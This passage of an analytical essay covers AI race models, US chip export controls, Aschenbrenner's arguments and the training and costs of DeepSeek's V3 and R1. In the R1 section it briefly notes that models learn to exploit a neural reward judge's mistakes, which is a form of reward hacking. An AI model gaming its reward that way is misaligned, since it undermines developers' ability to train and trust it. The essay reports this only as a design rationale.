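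Luck makes states more careful, because giving up safety no longer guarantees a win. The effect is largest when the states are equal. In the 2013 model, two equal teams take no precautions if there is any enmity between them. In the model with luck, equal states that know they are equal choose a safety of 2 ÷ (*m* × *e*), capped at 1. At *e* = 0.5, that is 0.8 for *m* = 5 and 0.2 for *m* = 20. Safety therefore falls to zero in a tied race in the 2013 model because that model assumes the slightest advantage decides the race.

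Luck also limits the warning that public knowledge makes a race riskier. In an example with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues find public knowledge riskier than private knowledge only when *m* is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer because it shows weak states that they have little chance, so they stop taking risks to win.

They expect races to become more decisive as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States was spending heavily on its programme and keeping results secret. If AI follows the same course, the pressure to cut corners will be greatest near the end, when the systems are most powerful.

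Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a trailing state may still run dangerous tests. Each state then bears only part of the consequences of its own carelessness, so it takes fewer precautions. If the two states' precautions count equally, enmity is at its maximum, and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, safety falls to half of what it would otherwise be, unless the starting level was high enough to hit the ceiling of 1.

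In another version of the model, some governments care less than others about avoiding a disaster. The paper assumes that democracies care more than autocracies, and supports this with research on wartime casualties. A democracy then chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because it is responding to a rival that chooses less safety. Nobody has shown that the assumption holds for Chinese and American AI policy.

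The historical cases in the paper are suggestive at best. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted of its missiles while hiding how few it had, and the US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead. The Americans hurried, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. After Sputnik, by contrast, the United States could see that it was only slightly behind, and it launched its own satellite four months later. Both cases show that beliefs about a rival affect how fast a state moves. They are much weaker evidence about safety, since the paper counts the missile build-up itself as the danger and acknowledges that the space race was probably less risky than many other technology races.

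### If a follower can wait

Teams in these models make one decision, but real developers can hold a system back while they learn more about it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft labelled preliminary, models two states whose knowledge grows over time. In each period a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait. A state that waits long enough may master the technology completely, but its rival may win or cause a disaster first.

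The main finding of *Safety Not Guaranteed* is that a close race can be safer than an unequal one. A trailing competitor that is highly hostile and fairly capable will gamble on a version of the technology it barely understands. Catching up makes it more careful, because it can then get the same performance at less risk. But if enmity is moderate, or the trailing competitor's technology is too poor to have much chance of winning, it waits, and the danger grows if it catches up.

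This contradicts the rule that a wider lead always means more safety. In the 2013 model, the threat from the follower lowers the leader's safety, but the follower never wins in equilibrium. In Stafford and colleagues' model, the follower may deploy. Cheap models that bring China closer would add to the danger under moderate enmity, as in the 2013 model, but might reduce it under high enmity. Export controls could also add to the danger, since a rival that is only somewhat behind may gamble, while one that falls far enough behind may give up. Stafford and colleagues caution against using the result to manipulate gaps. They think reducing enmity may work better, since higher enmity never makes the race safer in their model.

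They also find that making a technology safer can increase the overall danger, because states become willing to deploy versions they had been avoiding. In one example with enmity 0.3, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can if it carries less than about a 17% chance of disaster. Between 17% and 20% the follower holds back, and above 20% the leader does too. An improvement that lowers the technology's risk from just above one of these thresholds to just below it makes a disaster more likely. Larger improvements reduce the danger once states would deploy the technology anyway.

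Waiting also makes bargains possible. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader shares some of its discoveries and the follower gives up one kind of technology in return. The two can sometimes have reason to keep such a pact without outside enforcement, depending partly on how far ahead the leader is.

### If developers copy what works

In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) simulated a population of teams that race in pairs and tend to copy whichever behaviour has earned more, rather than calculating their best choice. Safe teams work at speed 1 and unsafe teams at a higher speed *v*, but an unsafe team loses all its gains with probability *p*.

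In a short race the final prize, *B*, outweighs anything a team earns along the way. Two safe teams finish together and get *B*/2 each. Two unsafe teams also share the prize but finish sooner, so each gets (1 − *p*) × *vB*/2 when payoffs are measured per unit of time. The safe pair does better if

*p* > 1 − 1/*v*

When a safe team meets an unsafe one, however, the unsafe team takes the whole prize, worth (1 − *p*) × *vB*, and the safe team gets nothing. Safe behaviour spreads only if its payoffs against both kinds of opponent add up to more than those of unsafe behaviour:

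*B*/2 + 0 > (1 − *p*)(*vB* + *vB*/2), or *p* > 1 − 1/(3*v*)

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Between them, all the teams would be better off if they all acted safely, but unsafe behaviour takes over. Adding teams widens this range, because one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. Starting safely and then copying the opponent's last move does not narrow the range, although this kind of reciprocity often sustains cooperation in longer games.

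In long races, by contrast, the prize is remote, so teams depend on what they earn at each step, and the chance that somebody exposes their unsafe work matters more than speed. Safe behaviour usually prevails, and Han and colleagues even find conditions in which regulators should encourage more risk.

The case for risk-taking needs a large caveat because Han and colleagues count only the developers' own gains and losses. The largest loss they count from a disaster is therefore what the developers stood to earn. In the example, they say unsafe development serves "social welfare" when the risk is below 33%. That threshold would be far too high for a technology that might kill people who have no share in the prize.

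Their later work also suggests that a race among companies may differ from a race between two countries, because two countries cannot form a network in which a few participants have many more connections than the rest. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) put the same game on such networks in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, and the simulations suggest that regulators could achieve a lot by influencing a few well-connected developers.

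### Which assumptions drive the results

The 2013 model accounts for the prize for winning through enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are bitter rivals or because the technology would give the winner a very large increase in power. If the advantage premise is false, the technology adds less to enmity, and a leader with a margin of 0.2 takes complete precautions once enmity is 0.2 or less. But belief in the premise is enough to raise enmity, even if the premise is false, because teams act on what they think is at stake. The published version of Han and colleagues' paper, *To Regulate or Not*, likewise argues that the race itself can have real consequences "whether real or not".

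All these models assume that safety reduces speed or performance, and without that assumption the race to the bottom disappears. The size of the reduction matters too. If concrete safety demands would affect the race by only 1 to 2%, as estimated on Astral Codex Ten, the American lead would be many times larger than that effect, and the 2013 model would predict no corner-cutting. But *s* = 1 in that model means no chance of disaster at all, and nobody knows how to achieve this for superintelligence or how many years it would take. The models show how competition affects precautions that developers know how to take, but leave out the possibility that the necessary ones don't exist yet.

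A smaller margin lowers safety even if a disaster harms only the leader. Suppose the follower gets 1 − *e* whenever it stays behind, even if the leader fails. It then overtakes only if *s* − Δ > 1 − *e*, and in the worked example the leader can choose a safety of 0.7 instead of 0.4 without being overtaken. Halving the margin lowers this to 0.6. Safety is lower when the disaster is shared because the follower then has a reason to overtake a careless leader. Stafford and colleagues find that their main results hold when a disaster harms only the state that causes it, and Han and colleagues get the same thresholds for short races whether or not competitors share the loss.

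In the 2013 model, making the potential catastrophe worse raises safety, because a rival's victory then seems mild by comparison, which lowers *e*. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes instead that a shared catastrophe cancels out of each side's calculation and so deters neither. It can cancel only if each side expects the danger to be about the same whoever deploys first. A government has a safety reason to let its rival win if it expects the rival to take more care as the rival's lead grows, but not if it thinks the rival will be just as reckless.

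## 2020 to 2024: computing power becomes the measure of the lead

In the race models, the modeller chooses how far ahead the leader is. Applying the models to the United States and China requires an estimate of the actual lead, and from 2020 many researchers and officials came to think that the best way to estimate it was to compare the two countries' computing power.

### Scaling laws

Their reason was a set of regularities called scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources that went into training it. For a language model, the usual measure of error is the loss, which is roughly how badly the model predicts the next word of a text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that the loss falls smoothly as parameters, data and compute grow. For compute, the law has the form

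loss = *k* × compute^(−*a*)

where *k* and *a* are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. If *a* is 0.05, for example, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 11%. That is a modest return, but a predictable one. A company can train some small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that later work changed the shape of the curves but still found strong returns to scale.

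According to Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable models doubled about every six months and grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. The computing power a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, which accounts for a factor of roughly 40 to 90. Most of the rest came from spending more on larger clusters of chips. Few organisations could afford that, and the first groups to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 had either a lot of compute or large grants from organisations that did.

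Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict whether a model can do a particular task. They also hold only for a given method, and a better method reaches a lower loss with the same compute. Compute therefore measures a lead well only between developers whose methods are about equally good.

### Why governments can restrict chips

Data and algorithms are information, which people can copy almost for free. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Chips are physical objects that officials can count, and while one developer is using a chip's computing power, nobody else can. Large clusters are also hard to hide, since one with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling.

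Very few companies can make the best chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the type of chip most developers use for AI. TSMC in Taiwan made about 90% of the advanced chips that outside customers ordered in 2020, and Samsung made the rest. TSMC relied on lithography machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor to supply it with data quickly. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron made nearly all of it, and demand exceeded supply.

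So Washington could affect the whole supply by influencing a handful of companies, most of them American or based in allied countries. That made compute a convenient target, but it does not show that compute decides who leads. Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a rough proxy for capability. The Biden administration also used this proxy at home in October 2023, when it ordered American developers to report any training run above 10^26 FLOP, a level that no publicly known model had yet reached.

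### The export controls

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first major controls on 7 October 2022 and tightened them twice in the next twenty-six months.

| Rule | Chips or memory restricted | Threshold | Chip-making |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | AI chips for China | Processing score of 4,800 or more, and links to other chips of 600 gigabytes a second or more | Supplies for Chinese factories making advanced processors and memory |
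| October 2023 | AI chips for China and more than forty other countries | Score of 4,800 or more, or a lower score with high performance for the chip's size | More types of machine |
| December 2024 | High-bandwidth memory for China | More than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre | 24 more types of machine, three types of software, and 140 companies added to a restricted list |

The processing score is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 4,992. Exporting chips above the limits required a licence, which the Bureau would normally refuse. The 2022 rule also covered many chips made abroad with American technology, so it applied to TSMC as well as Nvidia.

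The factory limits applied to processors at 14 or 16 nanometres and below, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced processes. The labels no longer match any physical size.

The first rule had a serious flaw because it restricted only chips that exceeded both limits, one on processing power and one on link speed. According to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, officials assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a chip that stayed under one of them. Instead, Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s, which slowed their links without reducing their processing power, and sold them in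 China as A800s. With slightly more redesign, it turned the H100 into the H800, whose links ran at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 900. DeepSeek later trained models on H800s. Former officials told CSIS that the administration understood the problem by December 2022, but did not change the thresholds until October 2023.

The second rule dropped the test of link speed and added a test of performance density, the processing score divided by the chip's area, because buyers could otherwise combine many small chips that were each below the limit. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory. The H20 was poor for training but good for running models, which often depends more on how quickly a chip reads its memory. The third rule restricted the memory itself, which Chinese companies needed for their own AI chips. It did not stop sales of the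 H20, because that chip's memory was already attached.

The stated purpose of the 2022 export rule was military. Its text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), lists nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, faster military decisions and mass surveillance among China's uses of advanced computing. It mentions China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 but makes no claim about superintelligence. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2022) traces the policy to a speech three weeks earlier by Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. Sullivan said it was no longer enough to stay a couple of generations ahead, and that for advanced chips the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". A government could want such a lead for military reasons without believing that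 the first to reach superintelligence wins.

Critics complained that the controls leaked and, conversely, that they would push China to build its own industry. Sastry and colleagues report that China had stockpiled equipment, and that Huawei was selling phones with a Chinese-made 7-nanometre chip by 2023. But China had been working towards independence long before 2022, so the phones cannot show how much the controls sped up that effort.

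### Aschenbrenner's essay

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner linked the export controls to the claim that the first to reach superintelligence wins. In *Situational Awareness*, he calls the controls "incredibly prescient" and argues that much more is at stake than the military uses described in the official texts. He expects automated research to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Robot factories would then turn the designs into weapons, and the economy would grow by tens of percent a year.

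Aschenbrenner thinks this would defeat even a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile. If he is right, the usual objection fails, because a country with weaker laboratories could no longer rely on its missiles. But he does not estimate how long such systems would take to design, test and build, and he admits that unknown obstacles could slow the work.

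He also bases his estimates of the necessary lead, which range from a few months to three years, on judgement rather than calculation. He thinks a lead of months could be enough in a fast intelligence explosion because AI systems could go from roughly human-level to far superhuman in that time.

He had little confidence that chip controls would preserve such a lead. China could already make 7-nanometre chips, the generation of the A100, and he estimated that Huawei's best chip cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance. Making the processor accounted for less than 5% of the price of an Nvidia chip, and chips made up 50 to 60% of the cost of a data centre, so tripling the manufacturing cost would add about 6% at most to the cost of the data centre. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and China had built about as much generating capacity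 in a decade as the United States had in total.

That argument is about price, but the controls mainly limit quantity. Cheap chips are of little use to a country that can make only a few. Aschenbrenner called the number of chips China could produce a critical open question. He was also somewhat puzzled that Chinese AI chips still used imported high-bandwidth memory, which nobody had restricted. The December 2024 rule restricted it six months later.

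He considered algorithms more important. He thought that America's better methods might soon give it the same advantage as a cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but that China could steal them, since someone could explain the key ideas in an hour-long call. In his account, the lead therefore depends on secrecy, as it did in Kokotajlo's.

The safety delay that Aschenbrenner had in mind required a long lead. A six-month delay would use up a quarter of a two-year lead, but it would put a country with a two-month lead four months behind. He dismissed an early treaty because either side could gain too much by breaking it. He wanted the United States to secure its lead first and then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on safety and the spread of weapons.

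This plan has a problem that the essay only partly addresses. If losing by months means permanent subjection, China has a strong reason to attack American data centres before the lead becomes secure, and Aschenbrenner himself expects "tremendous" incentives for first strikes. Nobody could hold a completely dominant America to its promise, either. In the 2013 race model, a two-year lead allows two years of precautions at maximum enmity and four years at half that level. Persuading both governments that second place is ruinous therefore reduces the safety that any lead can provide.

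### The Commission's recommendation

The race argument appeared in an official document in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people, but the Commission defined it as AI that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which is close to superintelligence.

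The Commission proposed long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest defence priority for the supplies they needed. The recommendation was not binding, but it went well beyond the export controls, which were meant to slow China whether or not America sped up. The Commission wanted America to speed up too, and its proposal makes sense only if China is a serious competitor for the same goal. Rendall and colleagues conclude that even in 2026 China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence.

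### What cheaper training does to a lead

Falling training costs seem to threaten any policy built on compute. Pilz, Heim and Brown had explained in 2023 why they need not, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, the paper that describes the access and performance effects. Their model has two steps:

operations = *f*ₕ(money spent)

performance = *f*ₐ(operations)

The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance falls as chips get cheaper and methods improve. From 2006 to 2021, the amount of computing a dollar could buy doubled about every two years. From 2012 to 2022, the compute needed to reach a standard level of image-recognition accuracy halved every nine months. Together, these trends imply a fall in cost by a factor of about 160 over four years. The actual cost of reaching that accuracy fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least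 200.

Suppose a leader trains with 10^26 FLOP and a follower with 10^25, and a new method makes training three times as efficient. The table gives their effective compute in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| | Follower | Leader | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Both use it | 3 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the follower uses it | 3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| Only the leader uses it | 1 | 30 | 30 |

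When both use the method, the follower can train models it could not train before, which is the access effect. The leader goes from 10 to 30, which is the performance effect, and remains ten times ahead. The follower would need slightly more than two such gains to reach 10, where the leader started, and by then the leader would be at 100.

If both sides' effective compute grows at the same steady rate, the lead in time is

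lead in years = log(ratio of compute) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

If compute budgets are fixed and methods improve threefold a year, a leader with ten times the follower's compute is 2.1 years ahead. CSIS cites estimates by the research institute Epoch AI that methods were improving threefold a year and computing resources were growing 4.6-fold. If both sides grow at the combined rate of 13.8-fold a year, the same tenfold advantage is a lead of only ten and a half months. A side can therefore have far more compute and still be only months ahead. Export controls that halved the follower's compute would add about seven and a half months to the lead in the first case and three in the second.

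In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz call the time before others can reproduce a new capability the "critical period". They want governments and leading developers to use it to prepare defences, for example by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This may not work in biology, where attack can be much easier than defence.

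The basic model assumes that every developer's spending stays constant, that all developers get the same improvements, and that they have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues then relax these assumptions. Large developers have increased their spending fastest and now publish much less about their methods, and both changes widen the lead. A follower can skip the training by stealing a model's parameters or using ones that have been released.

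A more basic challenge came later from researchers at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026), who argue that diminishing returns will let models trained with modest resources approach the best. For example, if *a* = 0.05 in the scaling formula and *k* is set so that the follower's loss starts at 1, the leader's starts at 0.89. After both gain a thousandfold in effective compute, the follower's loss is 0.71 and the leader's is 0.63. The difference has shrunk from 0.11 to 0.08, even though the leader still has ten times as much compute.

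Whether this erodes the leader's advantage depends on the use. Pilz and colleagues point out that the follower catches up on tasks where performance has a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, where accuracy passed 99% in the early 2000s. In direct contests such as trading, a competitor with a tiny edge can take most of the reward, and war may be similar. The leader could also run ten times as many copies of an equally good model.

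The table's second row may also overstate the follower's position. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that help at every scale from methods that help disproportionately at high compute. If a new method of the second kind triples the leader's efficiency but raises the follower's by only 50%, the ratio between them rises from 10 to 20, so a follower that invents and publishes such a method will fall further behind.

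## December 2024 to spring 2025: DeepSeek and the cost of a frontier model

DeepSeek gave the compute premise its first big public test. It released two open-weight models, V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and published papers on how it made them. V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on many benchmarks, for a reported training cost of less than $6 million. R1 is built on V3 and works through a problem step by step before it answers. It scored about as well as OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in mathematics and competitive programming.

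DeepSeek belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, cofounded in 2015. According to CSIS, High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips by mid-2022, when only four other Chinese companies, all large technology firms, had as many. Tiny gains in speed are profitable in fast trading, so High-Flyer already had engineers who knew how to get the most performance from a data centre.

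### How V3 saved compute

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an ordinary, or dense, model, every parameter is used for every token. V3 is a mixture of experts, so most of its parameters are in many small sub-networks called experts. For each token, the model scores every expert and uses only the few with the highest scores, plus some shared experts that it always uses. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the model's size as 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

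This cuts the arithmetic per token to about an eighteenth of what a dense model of the same size would need. The saving is smaller compared with a dense model of equal quality, because a dense model with 671 billion parameters would probably be better than V3. It doesn't save memory, because the chips still have to hold all the experts.

The method works badly if the model sends most tokens to a few experts, because the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually penalise uneven use during training, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added an adjustable bonus to each expert's score. After every training step, it lowered the bonus of experts that had received too many tokens and raised the bonus of those that had received too few.

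V3 also compresses the memory it uses for attention, which is how a transformer draws on earlier tokens. An ordinary transformer stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, for each earlier token in each of many parallel units called heads. V3 instead stores one short list per token that it can rebuild all the keys and values from, plus a small key that records the token's position. With 128 heads and 128 numbers in each key and value, ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. A compressed list of 512 numbers and a position key of 64 would take 576, about 2% as many. This helps mainly when the model is running, because a chip with more free memory can handle longer texts or more users at once.

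DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic in training with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory those numbers need and can double the speed of the arithmetic, but it makes rounding errors larger. The overall gain is less than a factor of two because some calculations still need higher precision. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report describes V3 as the first demonstration that 8-bit training works for an extremely large model.

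DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which have slower links between chips than H100s. So its engineers wrote software that lets the chips calculate while data is in transit, which hides nearly all of the delay. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, took this as strong evidence that DeepSeek had used H800s, since the work is most useful to someone with slow links.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek turned V3 into a reasoning model using reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training makes the rewarded attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes problems whose answers a program can check, including 26,000 in mathematics and 17,000 from programming contests. A correct answer in mathematics earns 1 and a wrong one 0, with a further reward for following the required format. DeepSeek did not use a neural network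 to judge these answers, because models learn to exploit the network's mistakes and retraining the network takes compute.

The standard algorithm for this kind of training, PPO, needs a second network called a value model, which predicts how much reward an answer will earn. The value model is usually about as large as the model in training. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, does without it. It samples a group of answers to the same question and compares each one with the rest:

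advantage = (reward of this answer − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

DeepSeek sampled 16 answers per question. If four are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the reasoning in the correct answers more likely. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

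GRPO removes one of the two large networks that PPO trains, but it reduces total compute by less than half because both methods use a lot of compute to generate answers. GRPO did not clearly produce better models. When Guo and colleagues compared the two algorithms on a smaller model, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but nearly as well after careful tuning.

Reinforcement learning alone raised the model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced answers that were hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in several stages, including training on about 800,000 example answers and a second round of reinforcement learning.

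| Test | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual questions) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 matched o1 in the mathematics and programming contests that most resembled its training, but scored well below it on factual knowledge. Guo and colleagues took o1's scores from OpenAI's own reports because they had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

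### What the $5.576 million covers

The V3 report lists the chip-hours for each stage of training and multiplies them by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek did the same for R1 in a later version of the R1 paper, which *Nature* published in 2025.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
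| V3: final adjustments | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The $294,000 reported in DeepSeek's peer-reviewed paper covers only the cost of turning V3 into R1. V3 had cost nineteen times as much, so someone starting from nothing would have needed about $5.9 million for both. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* nonetheless presents the paper as a vindication of the company's earlier claims.

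The V3 figure also leaves out most of what it takes to be able to train such a model:

- earlier research and experiments on methods and data, which the V3 report explicitly excludes
- any failed runs before the final one, which had no serious failures
- the staff
- the purchase of the chips, as opposed to two months' rent
- the training of an R1-series model whose reasoning DeepSeek distilled into V3, since 5,000 hours would hardly have been enough for that

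DeepSeek's cluster for V3 had 2,048 chips. Renting them for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $36 million, and the main run took 54 days. DeepSeek probably had many more chips. CSIS reports an estimate by the consulting firm SemiAnalysis, based on anonymous sources, that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation and had spent $1.63 billion on servers. That is almost 300 times the V3 figure, but only part of it could count toward V3, because servers last for years and these also had to run DeepSeek's models, train others and perhaps serve the hedge fund.

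Final training runs are usually a small part of the work of developing a model. Epoch AI's *R and D vs training compute* finds that they took up less than half of research compute at each of three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Three companies are too small a sample for reliably estimating DeepSeek's total research compute from its final run.

The $5.6 million is therefore not comparable with the billions that American companies spend on chips and research. A fairer comparison is with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Amodei considered the better model and says cost "a few $10M's" to train. That would make V3 several times cheaper, rather than hundreds of times. V3 may also have benefited from its competitors' work, because its training data included web pages with many answers from OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they did not deliberately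 include such answers in the last phase of the main training run. OpenAI suspected DeepSeek of deliberately distilling OpenAI's models.

### How much arithmetic it took

The chip-hours can be checked against the size of the model. Each active parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to adjust it. So

operations = 6 × active parameters × tokens = 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

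That is about a thirtieth of the 10^26 FLOP at which the Biden administration had required American developers to report a training run. Some people doubted that so little compute could produce such a good model. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* defends the figure, and calculates that the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical 8-bit speed. If DeepSeek had greatly understated its chip-hours, this percentage would be implausibly high. The check cannot detect a false token count, which outsiders cannot verify.

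Epoch AI had estimated that R1's reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million, a fifth of the figures for V3's main run. DeepSeek's later figures suggest much less. R1 took 147,000 chip-hours, 5.5% of the total for V3's main run. At the same chip speed, that would be about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP.

OpenAI has published so little about o1 that estimates of its compute are mostly guesses. In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI suggests using the R1 estimate as a baseline because the two models have similar scores, but warns that they probably differ in size. The R1 estimate was apparently about three times too high, so it cannot show whether DeepSeek needed less compute than OpenAI for this stage.

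### Was V3 ahead of the trend?

Training costs for a given level of performance were already falling quickly, so V3's cost should be compared with what that trend predicted for December 2024. Amodei guessed that costs fell about fourfold a year. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before he wrote his essay in January 2025, so by then an equally good model should have cost a third or a quarter as much. He judged V3 to be worse by the equivalent of a factor of two in compute, which lowers the expected cost to about an eighth of Sonnet's. V3 cost $5.6 million, an eighth of $45 million, so if Sonnet cost less than $45 million, V3 was slightly more expensive than the trend predicted. Amodei concluded that V3 was "on-trend at best".

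Outsiders cannot check this calculation, because Anthropic has not published Sonnet's exact cost and the factor of two is Amodei's own judgement of a competitor. DeepSeek does better in a comparison with Meta. Epoch AI notes that Llama 3 70B, released eight months before V3, took about twice as much compute and performed significantly worse. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves every eight months over the long run. If V3 had only kept pace with that trend, it would have matched Llama's performance rather than exceeded it.

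Both comparisons can be right if Meta's methods were behind those of Anthropic, which does not publish its own. In that case, V3 was ahead of published methods and close to what the leading companies were doing in private. Gregory Allen's CSIS report supports this view. He writes that American firms had already discovered some of DeepSeek's improvements and kept them secret, although others were new. He thinks the surprise was that a Chinese company had made the model, not that it was so cheap.

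### The market and the "Sputnik moment"

On 27 January 2025, DeepSeek's app overtook ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. The same day, Nvidia's shares fell about 17%, reducing the company's market value by roughly $600 billion. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had just called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", after the 1957 Soviet satellite that convinced many Americans they were falling behind.

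The timing suggests that investors were reacting to the attention rather than to new information about costs. DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure a month earlier, and R1, which set off the panic, was much less original than the earlier model. Amodei called the fall in Nvidia's shares "baffling". He suspected that R1 became famous partly because it showed users its reasoning, which o1 hid. The shares had mostly recovered by the time Allen wrote his report that spring.

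The comparison with Sputnik exaggerates what DeepSeek had achieved. The Soviet Union put a satellite into orbit before the United States did, whereas R1 came after o1. Amodei thought V3 performed nearly as well as American models seven to ten months older. But no Chinese company had come so close to the frontier before, and American officials now had to ask whether the export controls were working.

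### Had the export controls failed?

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), published two days after Nvidia's shares fell, argues that the controls may be speeding China up because Chinese engineers have learned to do more with limited computing power. DeepSeek's work on slow links is good evidence that the controls influenced what its engineers worked on, but much weaker evidence that the shortage helped them. A mixture of experts and compressed attention save money for anyone, and American companies were pursuing efficiency too. Lin and Heim add that if having less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would be leading the field.

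Liang did not think the shortage had helped. In a July 2024 interview quoted by CSIS, he said that money had never been a problem for DeepSeek and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He also said that Chinese companies needed two to four times as much computing power for the same results. Liang had reason to complain about a ban because he wanted more chips, but he was speaking months before the argument over V3 began, and his complaint is hard to reconcile with the idea that the controls helped DeepSeek.

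Allen, Amodei, and Lin and Heim all think the controls had not yet had time to work. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the first rule, and DeepSeek could legally buy H800s until October 2023. Allen reports that in the year when H800s were legal, Nvidia's sales to China were more than $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips, and there was almost no demand for smuggled chips. V3 therefore mostly reflects the flaw in the 2022 rule, which allowed H800 sales.

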